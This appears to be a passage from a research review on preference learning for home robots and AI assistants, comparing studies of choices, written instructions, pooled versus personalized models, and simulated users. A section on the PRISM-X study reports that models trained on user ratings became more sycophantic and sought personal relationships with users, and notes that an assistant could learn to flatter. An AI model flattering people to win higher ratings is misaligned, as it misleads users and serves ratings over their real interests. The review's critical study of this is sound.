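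In simulations with 100 users who each gave 30 rankings, information gain estimated the weights more accurately with 4 or 8 features, and CMA-ES-IG did so with 16 or 32. The behaviours that CMA-ES-IG showed improved steadily, while those chosen by information gain were on average no better at the end than at the start. Dennler and colleagues then simulated four robot tasks with 4 features each and concluded that CMA-ES-IG was no less accurate than information gain, within a margin of 0.03. Their own figures for one task, choosing a robot's voice, do not fit this conclusion, since CMA-ES-IG scored 0.80 and information gain 0.85 on a scale where 1 means that the estimated weights have exactly the right proportions.

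Fourteen people aged 19 to 32 then tried all three methods on two real robots. A JACO robot arm handed them a marker, a cup or a spoon, and a small tabletop robot called Blossom made gestures to express happiness, sadness or anger. A neural network had reduced the recorded handovers to 4 features and the gestures to 6. With each method, people spent about five minutes ranking three behaviours at a time, and then rated the experience. The 2024 and 2025 papers both report this same study of 14 people.

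| Method | Ease of use (0 to 8) | Robot seemed to adapt (0 to 8) | Overall ranking (0 = worst, 2 = best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES-IG | 5.50 | 5.18 | 1.48 |
| CMA-ES | 4.87 | 4.69 | 0.89 |
| Information gain | 5.13 | 4.48 | 0.63 |

CMA-ES-IG was significantly better than both alternatives on every measure, except that it was not significantly easier to use than information gain.

All these measures are people's impressions of the teaching. Dennler and colleagues did not test whether the learned weights predicted further choices. The two tasks had 4 and 6 features, a range in which information gain had been more accurate for simulated users, so participants may have preferred a method that learned their tastes slightly less well.

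For a home robot, that could still be the right method. A survey respondent puts up with dull questions for only twenty minutes, but an owner who sees no progress can stop answering for good. But if the robot shows her attractive runs early, she may believe it understands her and stop answering before it has learned about her papers.

### Where the features come from

The Fetch robot's designers chose its features by hand, and the handover features came from a network trained to compress recorded movements. Neither method guarantees that the features include what people care about. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025) tried to learn better features from how people browse.

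In one study, a small home robot called Kuri helped people find things around a room. Twenty-five people designed the signals it would use to show, for example, that it was searching or had found the item. They chose from more than 8,000 videos, sounds and head movements, either by answering questions with three options or by browsing a list and trying behaviours from it. On average, each person answered 15 questions, at 27 seconds each, and tried 73 behaviours while browsing, at 9 seconds each. A neural network then learned features that placed the behaviours a person had tried close together and far from those the person had ignored.

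The researchers tested these features on 42 new people, who each ranked five behaviours ten times. They fitted a reward model to 70% of each person's data and used it to predict the other 30%. For videos and sounds, features that combined browsing data with the compression method gave the most accurate predictions. For head movements, features based on browsing did no better than those from a network with random settings.

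Browsing data might help the tidying robot account for the papers its designer forgot. If enough people in a showroom skipped every run that disturbed a desk, the robot could learn to detect disturbed desks before anyone had named them as a feature. Dennler and colleagues add that people explore partly because they don't yet know what a robot can do, so owners may provide less browsing data once they are used to their robot.

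Even with the right features, a robot can't learn which ones matter to a person if they always vary together. On a cluttered table, for example, the shortest path for a robot carrying coffee may always cross the laptop. The software in *CRED* (2026) addresses this by rearranging the objects on a simulated table, or changing the surfaces of simulated roads, until it finds the layout and pair of paths that would make the person's answer most informative.

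Twenty-five people answered six questions per task about paths drawn as arrows on a picture of the scene. With designed scenes, the median correlation between the learned and intended rewards was 0.97 for the table task and 0.78 for the road task. With random scenes, it was 0.75 and 0.57, although the difference for the table task was not statistically significant. People also found the questions about designed scenes easier.

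These results come from preferences that the researchers assigned to participants. They asked participants to keep the coffee away from electronics and the delivery robot off asphalt, then compared the learned weights with weights the researchers had chosen, such as giving passing over electronics twice the weight of path length. Participants heard the instructions but not these weights, so the correlations partly measure how participants interpreted the instructions.

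### When answering is hard work

Most of the participants so far were students or other young adults, but the people who would benefit most from an assistive robot may find answering questions exhausting. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, worked with 10 adults with paralysis. They watched videos of a Stretch 3, a mobile robot with one arm, bringing objects to a person in a kitchen. Each participant then used three methods to express preferences about the robot's speed, how close it came and how often it announced what it was doing. A questionnaire took 4 minutes on average, and free comments, spoken or typed, took 6. The third method, choosing between pairs of settings, would have required 153 comparisons, and people had completed only about 41 when the researchers stopped them after 30 minutes. Participants rated the comparisons as more demanding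 than the comments on every measure of workload.

The comparison is unfair to choice-based methods because they don't require asking about every possible pair. At the participants' pace of about 44 seconds per comparison, the 15 questions in Bıyık and colleagues' first experiment would take about 11 minutes, which is still longer than commenting but far less than half an hour.

Comments can also describe interactions between features, which a simple weighted sum of those features leaves out. Shankar and colleagues imagine someone who prefers a fast robot to a slow one and a silent robot to a talkative one, but strongly dislikes a robot that is both fast and silent because it startles her. A conjoint researcher would have to add a term to the model and ask more questions to estimate it, whereas the person could explain the problem in a sentence.

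A language model turned the comments into rules, such as keeping further away when approaching from a certain side. The participants mostly approved of the rules, and three occupational therapists judged them safe. But the robot never acted on the rules, and Shankar and colleagues did not test whether comments captured people's preferences as accurately as comparisons. In *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2026), people likewise gave good ratings to rules that language models derived from their comments, but did not see the robot follow them. Approving a rule is a hypothetical choice, and someone who agrees that the robot should announce every movement may change her mind after hearing it do so all morning.

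### Studies of robots as products

Conjoint studies of robots measure which robot people would like to have, not how one person's robot should act. They resemble reward learning because people choose between robots that differ in a few attributes. Brauner calculated how important each attribute of his care robots was by dividing the range of its part-worths by the sum of all the ranges. Size accounted for 41%, locomotion for 28.5%, and the room and the design style for about 15% each. A manufacturer could use these figures to decide what to build, but they would not help a medium-sized robot on wheels decide how close to pass to its owner's chair. Brauner cites an earlier study of this kind, *Appearance Is Not Everything* by Klüber and Onnasch (2022), on the combinations of features that people prefer in care robots.

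Participants in such studies may also find it hard to picture life with the robot. Brauner's respondents rated the survey software and the clarity of the alternatives above 4.7 out of 5, but gave only 3.98 for how well they could imagine the technology in their own lives.

The method is the same, but the attributes differ. A manufacturer could run a conjoint study on robot behaviours, with passing distance and noise as attributes, and give every new robot the resulting averages as its starting point for hierarchical Bayes.

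### The evidence by marketing's standards

| Study | People | What each person did | Whose preference | How researchers judged the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basu and colleagues | 15 | rated 4 driving styles in 4 situations | own | ratings by passengers |
| Bıyık and colleagues, teaching the arm | 15 | 5 demonstrations, then 1 demonstration and 15 questions (or the reverse) | assigned | ratings of the real arm in new layouts |
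| Bıyık and colleagues, choosing questions | 15 and 12 | 30 questions per task | own | ratings of the questions and, in simulation, of the final behaviour |
| Dennler and colleagues, handovers and gestures | 14 | ranked behaviours for 5 minutes per method | own | ratings of the teaching |
| Dennler and colleagues, signals | 42 | 10 rankings of 5 behaviours | own | prediction of unseen choices |
| *CRED* | 25 | 6 questions per task | assigned | match with intended weights, and ratings |
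| Shankar and colleagues | 10 | questionnaire, comparisons and comments | own | ratings of workload and of written rules |

These studies have small samples, whereas the marketing experiments on adaptive questions and incentives used hundreds of people. If 10 out of 15 people prefer one robot to another, the 95% confidence interval for the share in the population runs from 38% to 88%, so most of the population might well prefer the other robot. Most of these studies had each person try every method, which removes some of the noise, but they can still detect only large differences.

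Only the study of signals tested its predictions on unseen choices by real people about their own preferences. Those choices came from the same series of rankings as the data used for fitting. Each person ranked only one type of signal, so if the researchers divided the 42 people evenly, each of the three results comes from about 14 people.

Participants' choices rarely had real consequences. The 25 people who designed signals for the Kuri came closest, because they then used their own signals to look for things with the robot. In the handover study, people physically took a spoon from the arm, which gave them a better idea of each option than a picture would, but their choices didn't affect anything they would have to live with afterwards. Several other studies relied on videos or simulations. *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback* (2025) presented the same navigation questions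 in virtual reality and in two flat views, which can show whether the display itself changes people's choices.

No study tested whether a robot's predictions still held after a delay. Basu and colleagues brought people back for a second session, but they measured people's style preferences only in that session.

The most serious gap is that none of the main comparisons tested a personalized robot against one that used a pooled model. As in Shenfeld and colleagues' test of chatbot responses, people may have liked what nearly everyone likes. The researchers could easily add this comparison by fitting one set of weights to everybody else's answers, having the robot perform both the pooled and personalized behaviours in random order, and asking the person which she would keep.

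The result would probably depend on the behaviour. Dennler and colleagues chose signals for their Kuri study partly because people's tastes in them vary widely, whereas in purely functional tasks people tend to settle on a few effective behaviours. For a task such as reaching past a block, a pooled model might therefore do about as well as a personal one, or even better if the personal model learns from the wrong behaviour. In the driving simulator, some people preferred the defensive car, which drove the same way for everyone, to a car that had learned from them.

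## Experiments with AI assistants told or shown what people want

Testing an AI assistant on hundreds of people costs little. Some researchers have compared a system trained on one person's choices with a system trained on everybody's, which the robot studies did not do. Others have asked whether an assistant learns more from a person's choices or written instructions.

### Choices compared with written instructions

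In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) asked 267 adults in the United States to choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. Each participant then wrote an instruction for an AI agent that would choose lotteries for them, and could look back at their choices while writing. For each participant, the researchers gave the 13 choices to one copy of Claude Opus 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, and the instruction to another. Both copies then predicted which lottery the participant would pick from each of 13 new pairs.

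Across 13 questions, the agent with the choices was right 74% of the time, the agent with the instruction 71%, and an agent told nothing about the participant 65%. The advantage of choices over instructions is small but statistically significant, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave similar results. The agent with the choices and the agent with the instruction disagreed on 25% of the questions, so the three-point gap means that the agent with the choices was right in about 56% of those cases.

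Participants had a financial reason to take both tasks seriously. At the end, the researchers drew one lottery from those that the agents and the participant had picked in the second round, and played it for real money. The 13 initial choices could affect this payment only through an agent's decisions, much as answers do in the RankOrder mechanism.

Just two choices were enough to match a written instruction if the lotteries were close in value, or if they came from a set designed to reveal departures from standard economic theory. Two easy choices raised accuracy only from 65% to 68%. In each easy choice, one lottery was clearly better or had a much higher average payout, so the choice was as uninformative as a lopsided conjoint question.

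Ellis and Huang also fitted a standard economic model to each person's 13 choices. It describes attitude to risk with a single number and adds logit noise. This model predicted 75% of the later choices, statistically indistinguishable from the language model's 74%. For choices that numbers can describe this well, a language model has no advantage over a method that marketing researchers would recognise and that takes much less computation.

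How well a language model learns from choices may also depend on the person's preferences. Kim, Kovach and colleagues (2024), in *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?*, gave language models the choices of simulated decision makers whose preferences were known. The models' recommendations improved with more choice data. But GPT learned ordinary risk aversion better than disappointment aversion, which means giving extra weight to outcomes that fall short of expectations. Claude learned well across the widest range of preferences.

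The 65% baseline may make personal information look more valuable than it is. An agent told nothing has to rely on its own assumptions about how people choose between lotteries. A pooled model fitted to the other 266 participants might have done better, and the gain from a person's own choices would then be less than nine points.

### Why people's instructions fell short

To find out whether the problem was written instructions in general or the people writing them, Ellis and Huang had Claude write an instruction for each participant, based on that participant's 13 choices. An agent that received only this instruction was right 73% of the time, about as often as one that received the choices. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for people's. Claude used the words "expected" and "value" about seven times as often as people did, and "highest" and "chance" about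 a fifth as often.

Words can therefore carry nearly all the useful information in 13 choices. But a longer text can describe each choice in detail, so this does not show that people could write such instructions with a little more effort. The quality of the instructions also depended on which model wrote them. Those written by GPT-5.4 gave only 71%, no better than people's own.

Instructions worked worst for people whose choices did not follow one simple rule. The economist Maurice Allais described one such pattern in 1953. Suppose a person prefers $10 for certain to an 80% chance of $14. Under expected utility theory, she should also prefer a 25% chance of $10 to a 20% chance of $14, since both probabilities are a quarter of what they were, but many people switch to the $14 option. Ellis and Huang gave each participant four opportunities to show such reversals. Among people who showed none,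 instructions and choices worked about equally well. Each additional reversal lowered the accuracy of instructions by 4.1 percentage points and the accuracy of choices by 2.6.

The tidying robot's owner could have the same difficulty. If she writes "Keep the noise down," she leaves out that she accepts noise when she is going out and that she would rather the robot be loud than move her papers. Her choices reflect these exceptions even if she never thinks to mention them.

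### Choosing which agent to trust

The agent that learned from choices was more accurate for 46% of participants, the agent that followed instructions was more accurate for 28%, and the two were equally accurate for the remaining 27%. Before the new lotteries, each participant had to decide which agent would act for them. Leaving out the ties, 56% picked the more accurate agent, which is not significantly better than chance. Most participants (82%) picked an agent they expected to be at least as good as the other, so the mistakes came mainly from wrong beliefs about the agents.

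The two agents disagreed on only about three of the 13 questions, though, so luck helped determine which did better for any one person, and even someone who knew her own preferences perfectly could not have predicted it reliably. Still, always picking the agent that was given the person's choices would have been right 62% of the time. A robot's owner may also be a poor judge of whether her written instructions describe her well. The robot could instead test whether her instructions or her past choices better predict other choices it has set aside.

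When the two sources conflicted, Claude followed the written instruction in 67% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 49%. A manufacturer that replaces one language model with another could therefore unintentionally change how much its robots rely on instructions.

### Individual training compared with pooled training

The lottery agents only read information about a person. Kirk and colleagues tested whether it helps to train a model on a person's past ratings. In the original PRISM study, in 2023, participants had described what they wanted from an AI and rated responses from chatbots, giving about 45 ratings each. Two years later, 530 of them, from 52 countries, came back for PRISM-X and talked to four models side by side without knowing which was which:

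- a generic model, Llama 3.1 8B, as its developer Meta had released it
- a pooled model, the same Llama trained further on all PRISM participants' ratings
- an individual model, trained on the same ratings with P-RLHF, which adds a learned representation of each user
- a prompted model, a generic Llama that read a description of the participant.

The description gave either demographic facts alone or those facts plus a summary GPT-4o wrote of the person's wishes and past ratings. Some of the prompted models used a larger Llama with 70 billion parameters.

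Participants wrote one opening message, saw four responses and picked their favourite. They then continued all four conversations for at least two minutes before ranking and rating the models. They did this for four kinds of conversation, including one about emotional wellbeing, which the training data had not covered.

| Model | Favourite after one response | Rating compared with generic (0 to 100 scale) | Weekly payment offered compared with generic |
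|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 31.8% | +5.78 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.33 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | 0 | $0 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.61 | −$0.22 |

Training on people's ratings clearly helped, and the advantage was similar in all four kinds of conversation. Most of the advantage came from ratings by people in general. The individual model scored only 1.46 points higher than the pooled one, a quarter of its lead over the generic model. This difference was statistically significant, but the difference in first choices fell just short of significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.054), and there was no clear difference in the final rankings.

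The pooled model may have been partly personalized already, because someone who always asks about religion will get answers shaped by the ratings of others who asked about religion. Kirk and colleagues suggest that this could explain part of the small gap. This kind of personalization would not help people who ask the same question but want different answers.

The willingness-to-pay figures support the same order, but they came from a Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure in which nobody actually had to pay, so they are open to the usual hypothetical bias. The ten-cent difference between the individual and pooled models was again of borderline significance.

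The prompting result is a poor guide to current assistants. Llama 3.1 8B was small and already old at the time of the experiment, and a stronger model might use a description of a person much better. The descriptions also differed from those in the lottery experiment, where people wrote instructions for the exact task the agent would perform. The training data was limited to ratings of 2023 chatbots that had been told to keep their answers under 50 words.

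### What the higher ratings rewarded

The trained models' first responses averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model and 262 for the prompted one. Each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds that a participant would pick a response by 1.57. When Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the individual model kept a significant advantage over the generic one, but the pooled model lost more of its lead. The prompted model's disadvantage in choices and rankings mostly disappeared. A manufacturer comparing these models without checking length could have concluded that describing a person to an assistant does harm, when people may mostly have disliked the shorter answers.

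Training also made the models more sycophantic, meaning they agreed too readily and flattered the user. A language model scored every conversation from 1 to 10 on several traits. The trained models scored 0.50 higher on sycophancy, 0.63 higher on seeking a personal relationship with the user, and 0.46 higher on giving specific answers. With length held constant, an extra point of specificity went with a rating 4.9 points higher, and an extra point of sycophancy with a rating 2.3 points higher. Multiplying these rating differences by the trained models' increases suggests that specificity added about 2.2 points to their ratings and sycophancy about 1.1. These estimates are rough because they rely on correlations.

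An assistant that learned each user's preferences perfectly from such ratings would still learn to flatter people who enjoy flattery. Similarly, if the tidying robot's owner rates runs higher when it praises her tidy habits afterward, it may learn to praise her more when she only wanted a clean floor. Kirk and colleagues did not measure long-term effects, but they warn that traits people reward in a short conversation may not benefit them over months.

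### What people did, and what they said they wanted

The different ways of asking people about the models agreed fairly well. In 72% of cases, the model with the highest rating also had the highest payment offer. People's behaviour matched their answers much less. The model they wrote to first, or wrote to most, was the one they said they preferred only 30% to 39% of the time, compared with about 25% by chance.

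People's answers may still have been right. The experiment required participants to talk to all four models, and someone may write more to a model because it has misunderstood her. How much people write is a weak sign of which model they prefer, which matters for any system that tries to learn people's preferences by watching them.

People's stated wishes seemed very stable. When participants were shown their 2023 descriptions of how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that the descriptions still reflected their preferences, although the share who used AI daily had risen from 5% to 32%. When allowed to edit the descriptions, 47% did, mostly making small changes. Seeing their own words may have encouraged people to agree with them, and a general wish such as "be honest and helpful" is easy to keep endorsing. The 92% agreement is weak evidence that someone would still make the same trade-off between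 brevity and detail, for example.

Participants also rated how acceptable they found different ways of personalizing an assistant. Active methods, in which people state their preferences or rate responses, averaged 74 out of 100, compared with 53 for passive methods, which draw on information such as demographics or chat history. People saw chat history as useful but felt that using it took away some of their control. They were least willing to accept inferences from psychological characteristics or physical reactions. People may therefore prefer a robot that asks them questions to one that learns by observing them, even if both learn the same preference weights.

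### General priorities and specific requests

Chen and colleagues' reanalysis of the original PRISM ratings helps to explain why personal information added so little. They compared responses to the same message, so differences between topics could not affect the results. A response one standard deviation longer than the others was rated 5.6 points higher out of 100. Refusals and disclaimers lowered ratings by 2.1 points.

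Stated priorities matched ratings when the researchers measured attributes by other participants' impressions of each model, but a priority one standard deviation higher increased that attribute's effect on ratings by only about 0.9 points. When they computed attributes from the text instead, for example by counting cautious phrases to represent safety, priorities made no detectable difference on average. People who say they value factual answers probably mean answers that seem factual to them, and counting the numbers in the text is a poor measure of that.

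Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones, and those who had asked for longer answers gave it more. Their relative priorities among the seven general attributes did not predict this weight. But the survey had no question about length, so asking participants directly might have worked as well as waiting for them to complain.

Chen and colleagues then tested whether any of this helped to predict which of two responses a person would rate higher. A pooled model that ignored individual differences was right for 65.8% of pairs. Adding information about a person had these effects:

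| Change to the pooled model | Effect on accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Add specific feedback from the person's other conversations | +0.13 |
| Add weights learned from the person's other ratings | −0.02 |
| Add stated priorities, combined with text measures | −0.23 |
| Add demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| Use a more flexible pooled model instead | +1.11 |

Specific feedback corrected about one prediction in 800, and the more flexible pooled model corrected about one in 90. Even the gain from feedback is uncertain, because it was the best-supported of 12 comparisons and the researchers did not adjust for multiple comparisons.

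People differed in what they valued. On a standardized scale, the average weight they put on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation between people of 0.17. If these weights follow a normal distribution, only about 9% of people preferred shorter answers when the other features were equal. A pooled model that favours longer answers therefore correctly predicts the direction of preference for the other 91%, although the strength of that preference varies widely. Knowing exactly how much a person likes long answers will seldom change which of two responses we expect her to prefer.

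Participants had a median of six conversations, which was also too few to measure one person's weights. When Chen and colleagues estimated each person's weights separately from two halves of their conversations, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02. In simulations where people's weights really differed by as much as the team had found, the correlation never rose above 0.05. With so little information about each person, hierarchical Bayes would keep individual estimates close to the average.

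### Readers with little taste in common

People may differ more over literature than over chatbot answers. In *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) had 60 people answer a survey about their reading habits and then choose between pairs of short literary texts 100 times. People who judged the same pairs agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance.

The researchers trained a separate copy of a small language model for each reader. When trained on 90 of a reader's choices, the model predicted 75.8% of the reader's other choices, and when trained on 15 it predicted about 70%. OpenAI's o4-mini, given only a reader's survey answers, was right 61% of the time. Language models given only five example choices were right 55% to 56% of the time. o4-mini did slightly worse with both the survey answers and five examples than with the survey answers alone.

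The 75.8% is probably too high. Each test had only ten pairs, and Chung and colleagues reported whichever of ten training stages scored best on it. If ten models guessed independently at random on such a test, the best would score 74% on average. Successive stages of one model are not independent, so the true inflation must be smaller, but it could still be several percentage points. Logistic regression, a simpler method without this selection, scored about 62% using the same 90 choices. That is hardly better than the 61% from survey answers alone, so the study is weaker evidence for using people's choices rather than their statements than its headline figures suggest.

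### Simulated users

Researchers have tested many personalization methods mainly on simulated users, who cost little and don't tire. Kirk and colleagues checked how well such users stand in for real ones by repeating their experiment with GPT-4o playing each returning participant. GPT-4o received the person's demographics, values and wishes for AI. In one version, it read the participant's real conversations and ranked the four models. In another, it held its own conversations with the models before ranking them.

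Both versions came close to the overall popularity of the four models, with a correlation of 0.98 or higher with people's rankings, although a correlation based on four models is easy to inflate. When GPT-4o read the real conversations, it ranked the pooled model above the individual one, while people had ranked the individual one higher. Researchers need this comparison to tell whether personalization works.

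Predictions for individual people were much worse. GPT-4o identified a person's favourite model 40% of the time when it read that person's conversations and 32% when it held its own conversations, compared with 25% for random guessing. People are not perfectly consistent either, but the model they rated highest was also the one they ranked first 69% of the time.

The simulated users were also unlike real people in ways that could mislead a designer:

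- **Position.** In its own conversations, GPT-4o ranked the model in the first position best 45% of the time and the model in the last position 7% of the time. For people, every position won between 23% and 29% of the time.
- **Variety.** Conversations by different simulated users resembled each other far more than those by different people did. They also avoided sensitive topics that people raised, such as abortion.
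- **Flattery.** Simulated users were much more agreeable from the start. In real conversations, flattery by the user and flattery by the model reinforced each other. In the simulated ones, the model became less flattering after a flattering message, so a designer would not have seen the problem grow.

GPT-4o is an old model, and Kirk and colleagues used a simple method that newer simulators may improve on.

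Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, tested language models as respondents in conjoint surveys. They gave five models the demographics of each real respondent in six published political studies, which included 13 survey set-ups, along with the choice tasks that person had seen. All five models reproduced how often people had chosen profiles with each attribute level. This test is easy to pass, because if half the candidates in a survey are women, about half of the chosen candidates will be women even when a respondent picks at random.

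The models did worse on harder tests. They often predicted the direction of an attribute's effect correctly but got its size wrong, frequently by more than the typical effect in a conjoint study. In every combination that the researchers could test, predictions of individual choices scored below the required 0.7, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Human inconsistency can't fully explain these low scores. If respondents made errors about 13% of the time, as in Clayton and colleagues' repeated political studies, someone who knew their true preferences could still predict about 87% of their choices.

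Results also varied more between language models than ordinary sampling error would explain, so a researcher could reach a different conclusion just by switching models. Hung and colleagues add that the published studies may have been in the models' training data, so the models might do worse on a survey whose results are unpublished.

More detailed information about a person may help. In *Your Reviews Replicate You*, Xuan, Hwang and Lee (2026) built "digital twins" of 200 Reddit users by letting a language model search each user's past posts. They tested the twins on 163 statements in which a user had compared two features of computer monitors, using only posts written before each statement. They report 87.73% accuracy, but their counts of 149 correct and 14 incorrect answers would give 91.4%. They did not report how well a model without the posts would have done, which matters because many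 users may share the popular view. The twins then answered a full conjoint survey about monitors, but the researchers did not ask the real users the same questions.

If a robot manufacturer used simulated owners as the reference population for hierarchical Bayes, their average part-worths might be a usable first guess, but the spread between owners would be much too small if they are as alike as the simulated users in PRISM-X. In the earlier example, owners' part-worths for untouched papers had a variance of 0.25, and six answers moved the robot's estimate for its owner from 0.60 to 0.85. If the variance among simulated owners were 0.05, the same answers would move the estimate only to 0.66, and the robot would ignore most of what its owner told it.

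### Why the gains vary so much

Personal information seems valuable in some of these studies and almost worthless in others, but they measured its value in different ways.

| Study | Personal information | Compared with | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellis and Huang | 13 lottery choices | an agent told nothing | 9 points of accuracy |
| Ellis and Huang | a written instruction | an agent told nothing | 6 points of accuracy |
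| Chung and colleagues | 90 choices between texts | random guessing | 12 to 26 points of accuracy |
| Kirk and colleagues | about 45 ratings | a generic model | 5.8 points on a rating scale |
| Kirk and colleagues | about 45 ratings | a pooled model | 1.5 points on a rating scale |
| Chen and colleagues | feedback from other conversations | a pooled model | 0.13 points of accuracy |

The choice of baseline explains much of the disagreement. In PRISM-X, the same individual model gained four times as much over the generic model as over the pooled one. The large gains in the other two studies come from comparisons with an agent told nothing or with random guessing, and neither study tested how well a pooled model predicts individual choices. The gain over a pooled model matters most to a robot maker, because the maker can install a pooled model in every robot without asking the owner anything.

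The tasks also differ in how much there is to learn about each person. A single number for a person's attitude to risk predicts lottery choices about as well as a language model does, so two well-chosen answers provide much of the information needed to predict those choices. Chatbot responses differ in length, tone, relevance and much else, and the importance of each depends on the question. We may learn less about someone's taste in responses from 45 ratings in a handful of conversations than we learn about their attitude to risk from two choices.

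Personalization also has more room to help when people disagree. Nearly everyone prefers a relevant answer to an irrelevant one, so a pooled model already achieves most of the accuracy that any model could. The readers agreed so little that even a perfect pooled model could have predicted only about 69% of their individual choices. The tidying robot probably faces both situations. Few owners want it to knock over a lamp, but they may disagree completely about where to put a stack of papers.

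Noise in people's answers makes every gain look smaller, but it can't explain why personal information added only 0.13 points in the PRISM data. Correcting for an error rate as high as the one in the political surveys would raise that gain only to about 0.18.

The studies also seem to disagree about whether it is worth asking people what they want, mostly because people said different kinds of things. Ratings of how important factual answers are, or a list of demographic facts, did little or nothing to predict which responses people would like. An instruction written for the lottery task and a complaint that answers were too long both helped. The tidying robot would probably learn little by asking its owner how much she values tidiness. It could learn more from an instruction like "never move anything on the desk", and then offer her a few choices to find out whether she really means never.

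## Learning from an owner's everyday behaviour

The tidying robot could also learn about its owner without asking her anything, from which runs she stops, which papers she puts back where they were, and which evenings she turns it off. An AI assistant could learn from which drafts its user rewrites and which she sends unchanged, and from her purchases, if she lets it see them. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes explicit signals, such as corrections and ratings, from implicit ones, such as behavioural patterns and response times. Explicit signals are often more informative, but people give few of them, so designers frequently rely on implicit ones.

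The logit can treat an edit as a choice of the new text over the old, just as it treats a stop signal as a choice of when to stop. But changing something takes effort. Suppose the owner can switch a loud run to quiet by getting up and pressing a button. If quiet is worth 1.0 to her and the effort of getting up subtracts 0.7, she will press the button 57% of the time. A robot that ignores the effort will estimate that quiet is worth only 0.3 to her. If the effort subtracts 1.5, she will press the button 38% of the time, and the robot will conclude that she prefers the loud run. Similarly, when she lets a run continue, this shows only that it wasn't bad enough to be worth the effort of stopping.

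### What assistants store in late 2026

The leading assistants keep what they learn about a person mostly as text. ChatGPT can use custom instructions, saved memories, past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail (OpenAI, *Memory in ChatGPT*). A background process creates many of its memories by combining information from many conversations (OpenAI, *Dreaming*, 2026). Claude adds to its memory during a chat and stores the result in short files that the user can read, edit or delete (Anthropic, *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*). It can also search past chats. Gemini users can save sentences such as "Always give me vegetarian recipes" (Google, *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*). Gemini also searches a user's emails, photos and other data for details relevant to a request, then places them in the model's working memory (Venkatachary, *Building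 Personal Intelligence*, 2026).

None of these companies mentions in these documents that it estimates reward weights for individual users, though they could be doing so without disclosing it. OpenAI and Google also train models on some users' chats, but they describe this as a way to improve their models generally.

Text is good at expressing constraints. For example, OpenAI tests whether ChatGPT suggests vegetarian meals to someone who has mentioned being vegetarian. ChatGPT's score on OpenAI's measure of how well it follows preferences rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. Trade-offs are harder to write down. One of OpenAI's examples is a traveller who likes hotels with strong air conditioning and prefers a quiet dinner to a crowded bar. If the hotel with the best air conditioning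 is next to the loudest bars, the assistant has to guess which preference matters more to her. A few conjoint questions could settle this, although part-worths would leave out the reasons and exceptions that a sentence can include.

### Why behaviour can mislead

People choose only among options they know they have. An owner who doesn't know about the robot's quiet mode won't use it, however much she dislikes noise. The attributes of options also vary together more in daily life than in a well-designed survey, sometimes because of the robot. If it does its loud runs only when she is out, she will never interrupt one, and it may infer that noise doesn't bother her.

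The robot's earlier guesses also affect how much data it collects about each option. Suppose it initially predicts that she prefers loud, fast runs, and over 100 evenings it does 90 of those and 10 quiet ones. She lets 80% of the loud runs and 90% of the quiet ones finish. The log then contains 72 completed loud runs and 9 completed quiet ones, so loud runs look eight times as popular even though she accepts quiet ones more readily. The robot should compare rates instead of totals, and should sometimes pick a run at random. Replacing a quiet, slow run worth 2.8 to her with a loud, fast one worth 2.4 on one evening in ten reduces the average value by only 0.04 per evening.

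Even a purchase, which economists regard as good evidence of preference because it costs money, is easy to misread. Venkatachary acknowledges that Gemini may recommend heavy metal concerts to someone who bought tickets as a present for his brother, or the sequel to a book that the user returned the next day. Woodward (2026), in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, imagines a father who appears in hundreds of photos at a golf course. Gemini might assume that he loves golf, when he is there because he loves his son. Users can correct such mistakes, but Venkatachary says Gemini sometimes overlooks corrections. Usage can be just as hard to interpret. In PRISM-X, the chatbot that people wrote to most was their stated favourite only slightly more often than expected by chance.

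### Engagement and considered preference

People can also do things they would rather not do. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give the example of a party guest who absent-mindedly eats a whole bowl of crisps. A host who infers that the guest wants more will refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping someone takes it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it might be right.

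Their model describes someone looking at a series of items on an online platform. She has an impulsive side and a considered side, and the model treats the considered side's preferences as her real ones. It has four quantities:

- v is the average value of an item to her considered side, for as long as that side is interested.
- W is what she could have gained by spending the same time elsewhere.
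- q is the probability, after each item, that her considered side is still interested.
- p is the probability that an item hooks her impulsive side, which makes her go on to the next one automatically.

Her visit has two parts. While her considered side is interested, which lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average, she gains v − W per item. After that, she keeps going only as long as her impulsive side is hooked, which lasts for another p/(1 − p) items on average, and she loses W on each. Therefore

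expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected benefit is negative, she stays away altogether. The table shows what happens with v = 1.5 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.86 | 0 | 7 | 3.5 |
| More compulsive | 0.80 | 0.67 | 7 | 0.5 |
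| More compulsive still | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

A platform that measures only the length of visits can't distinguish the second row from the third. If it keeps making its content more compulsive, visits get longer until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p can change, the content that produces the longest visits gives her no net benefit. This happens even if the platform is trying to make her happy. But if more compulsive content is also more valuable to her considered side, visits can get longer and benefit her more, up to a point.

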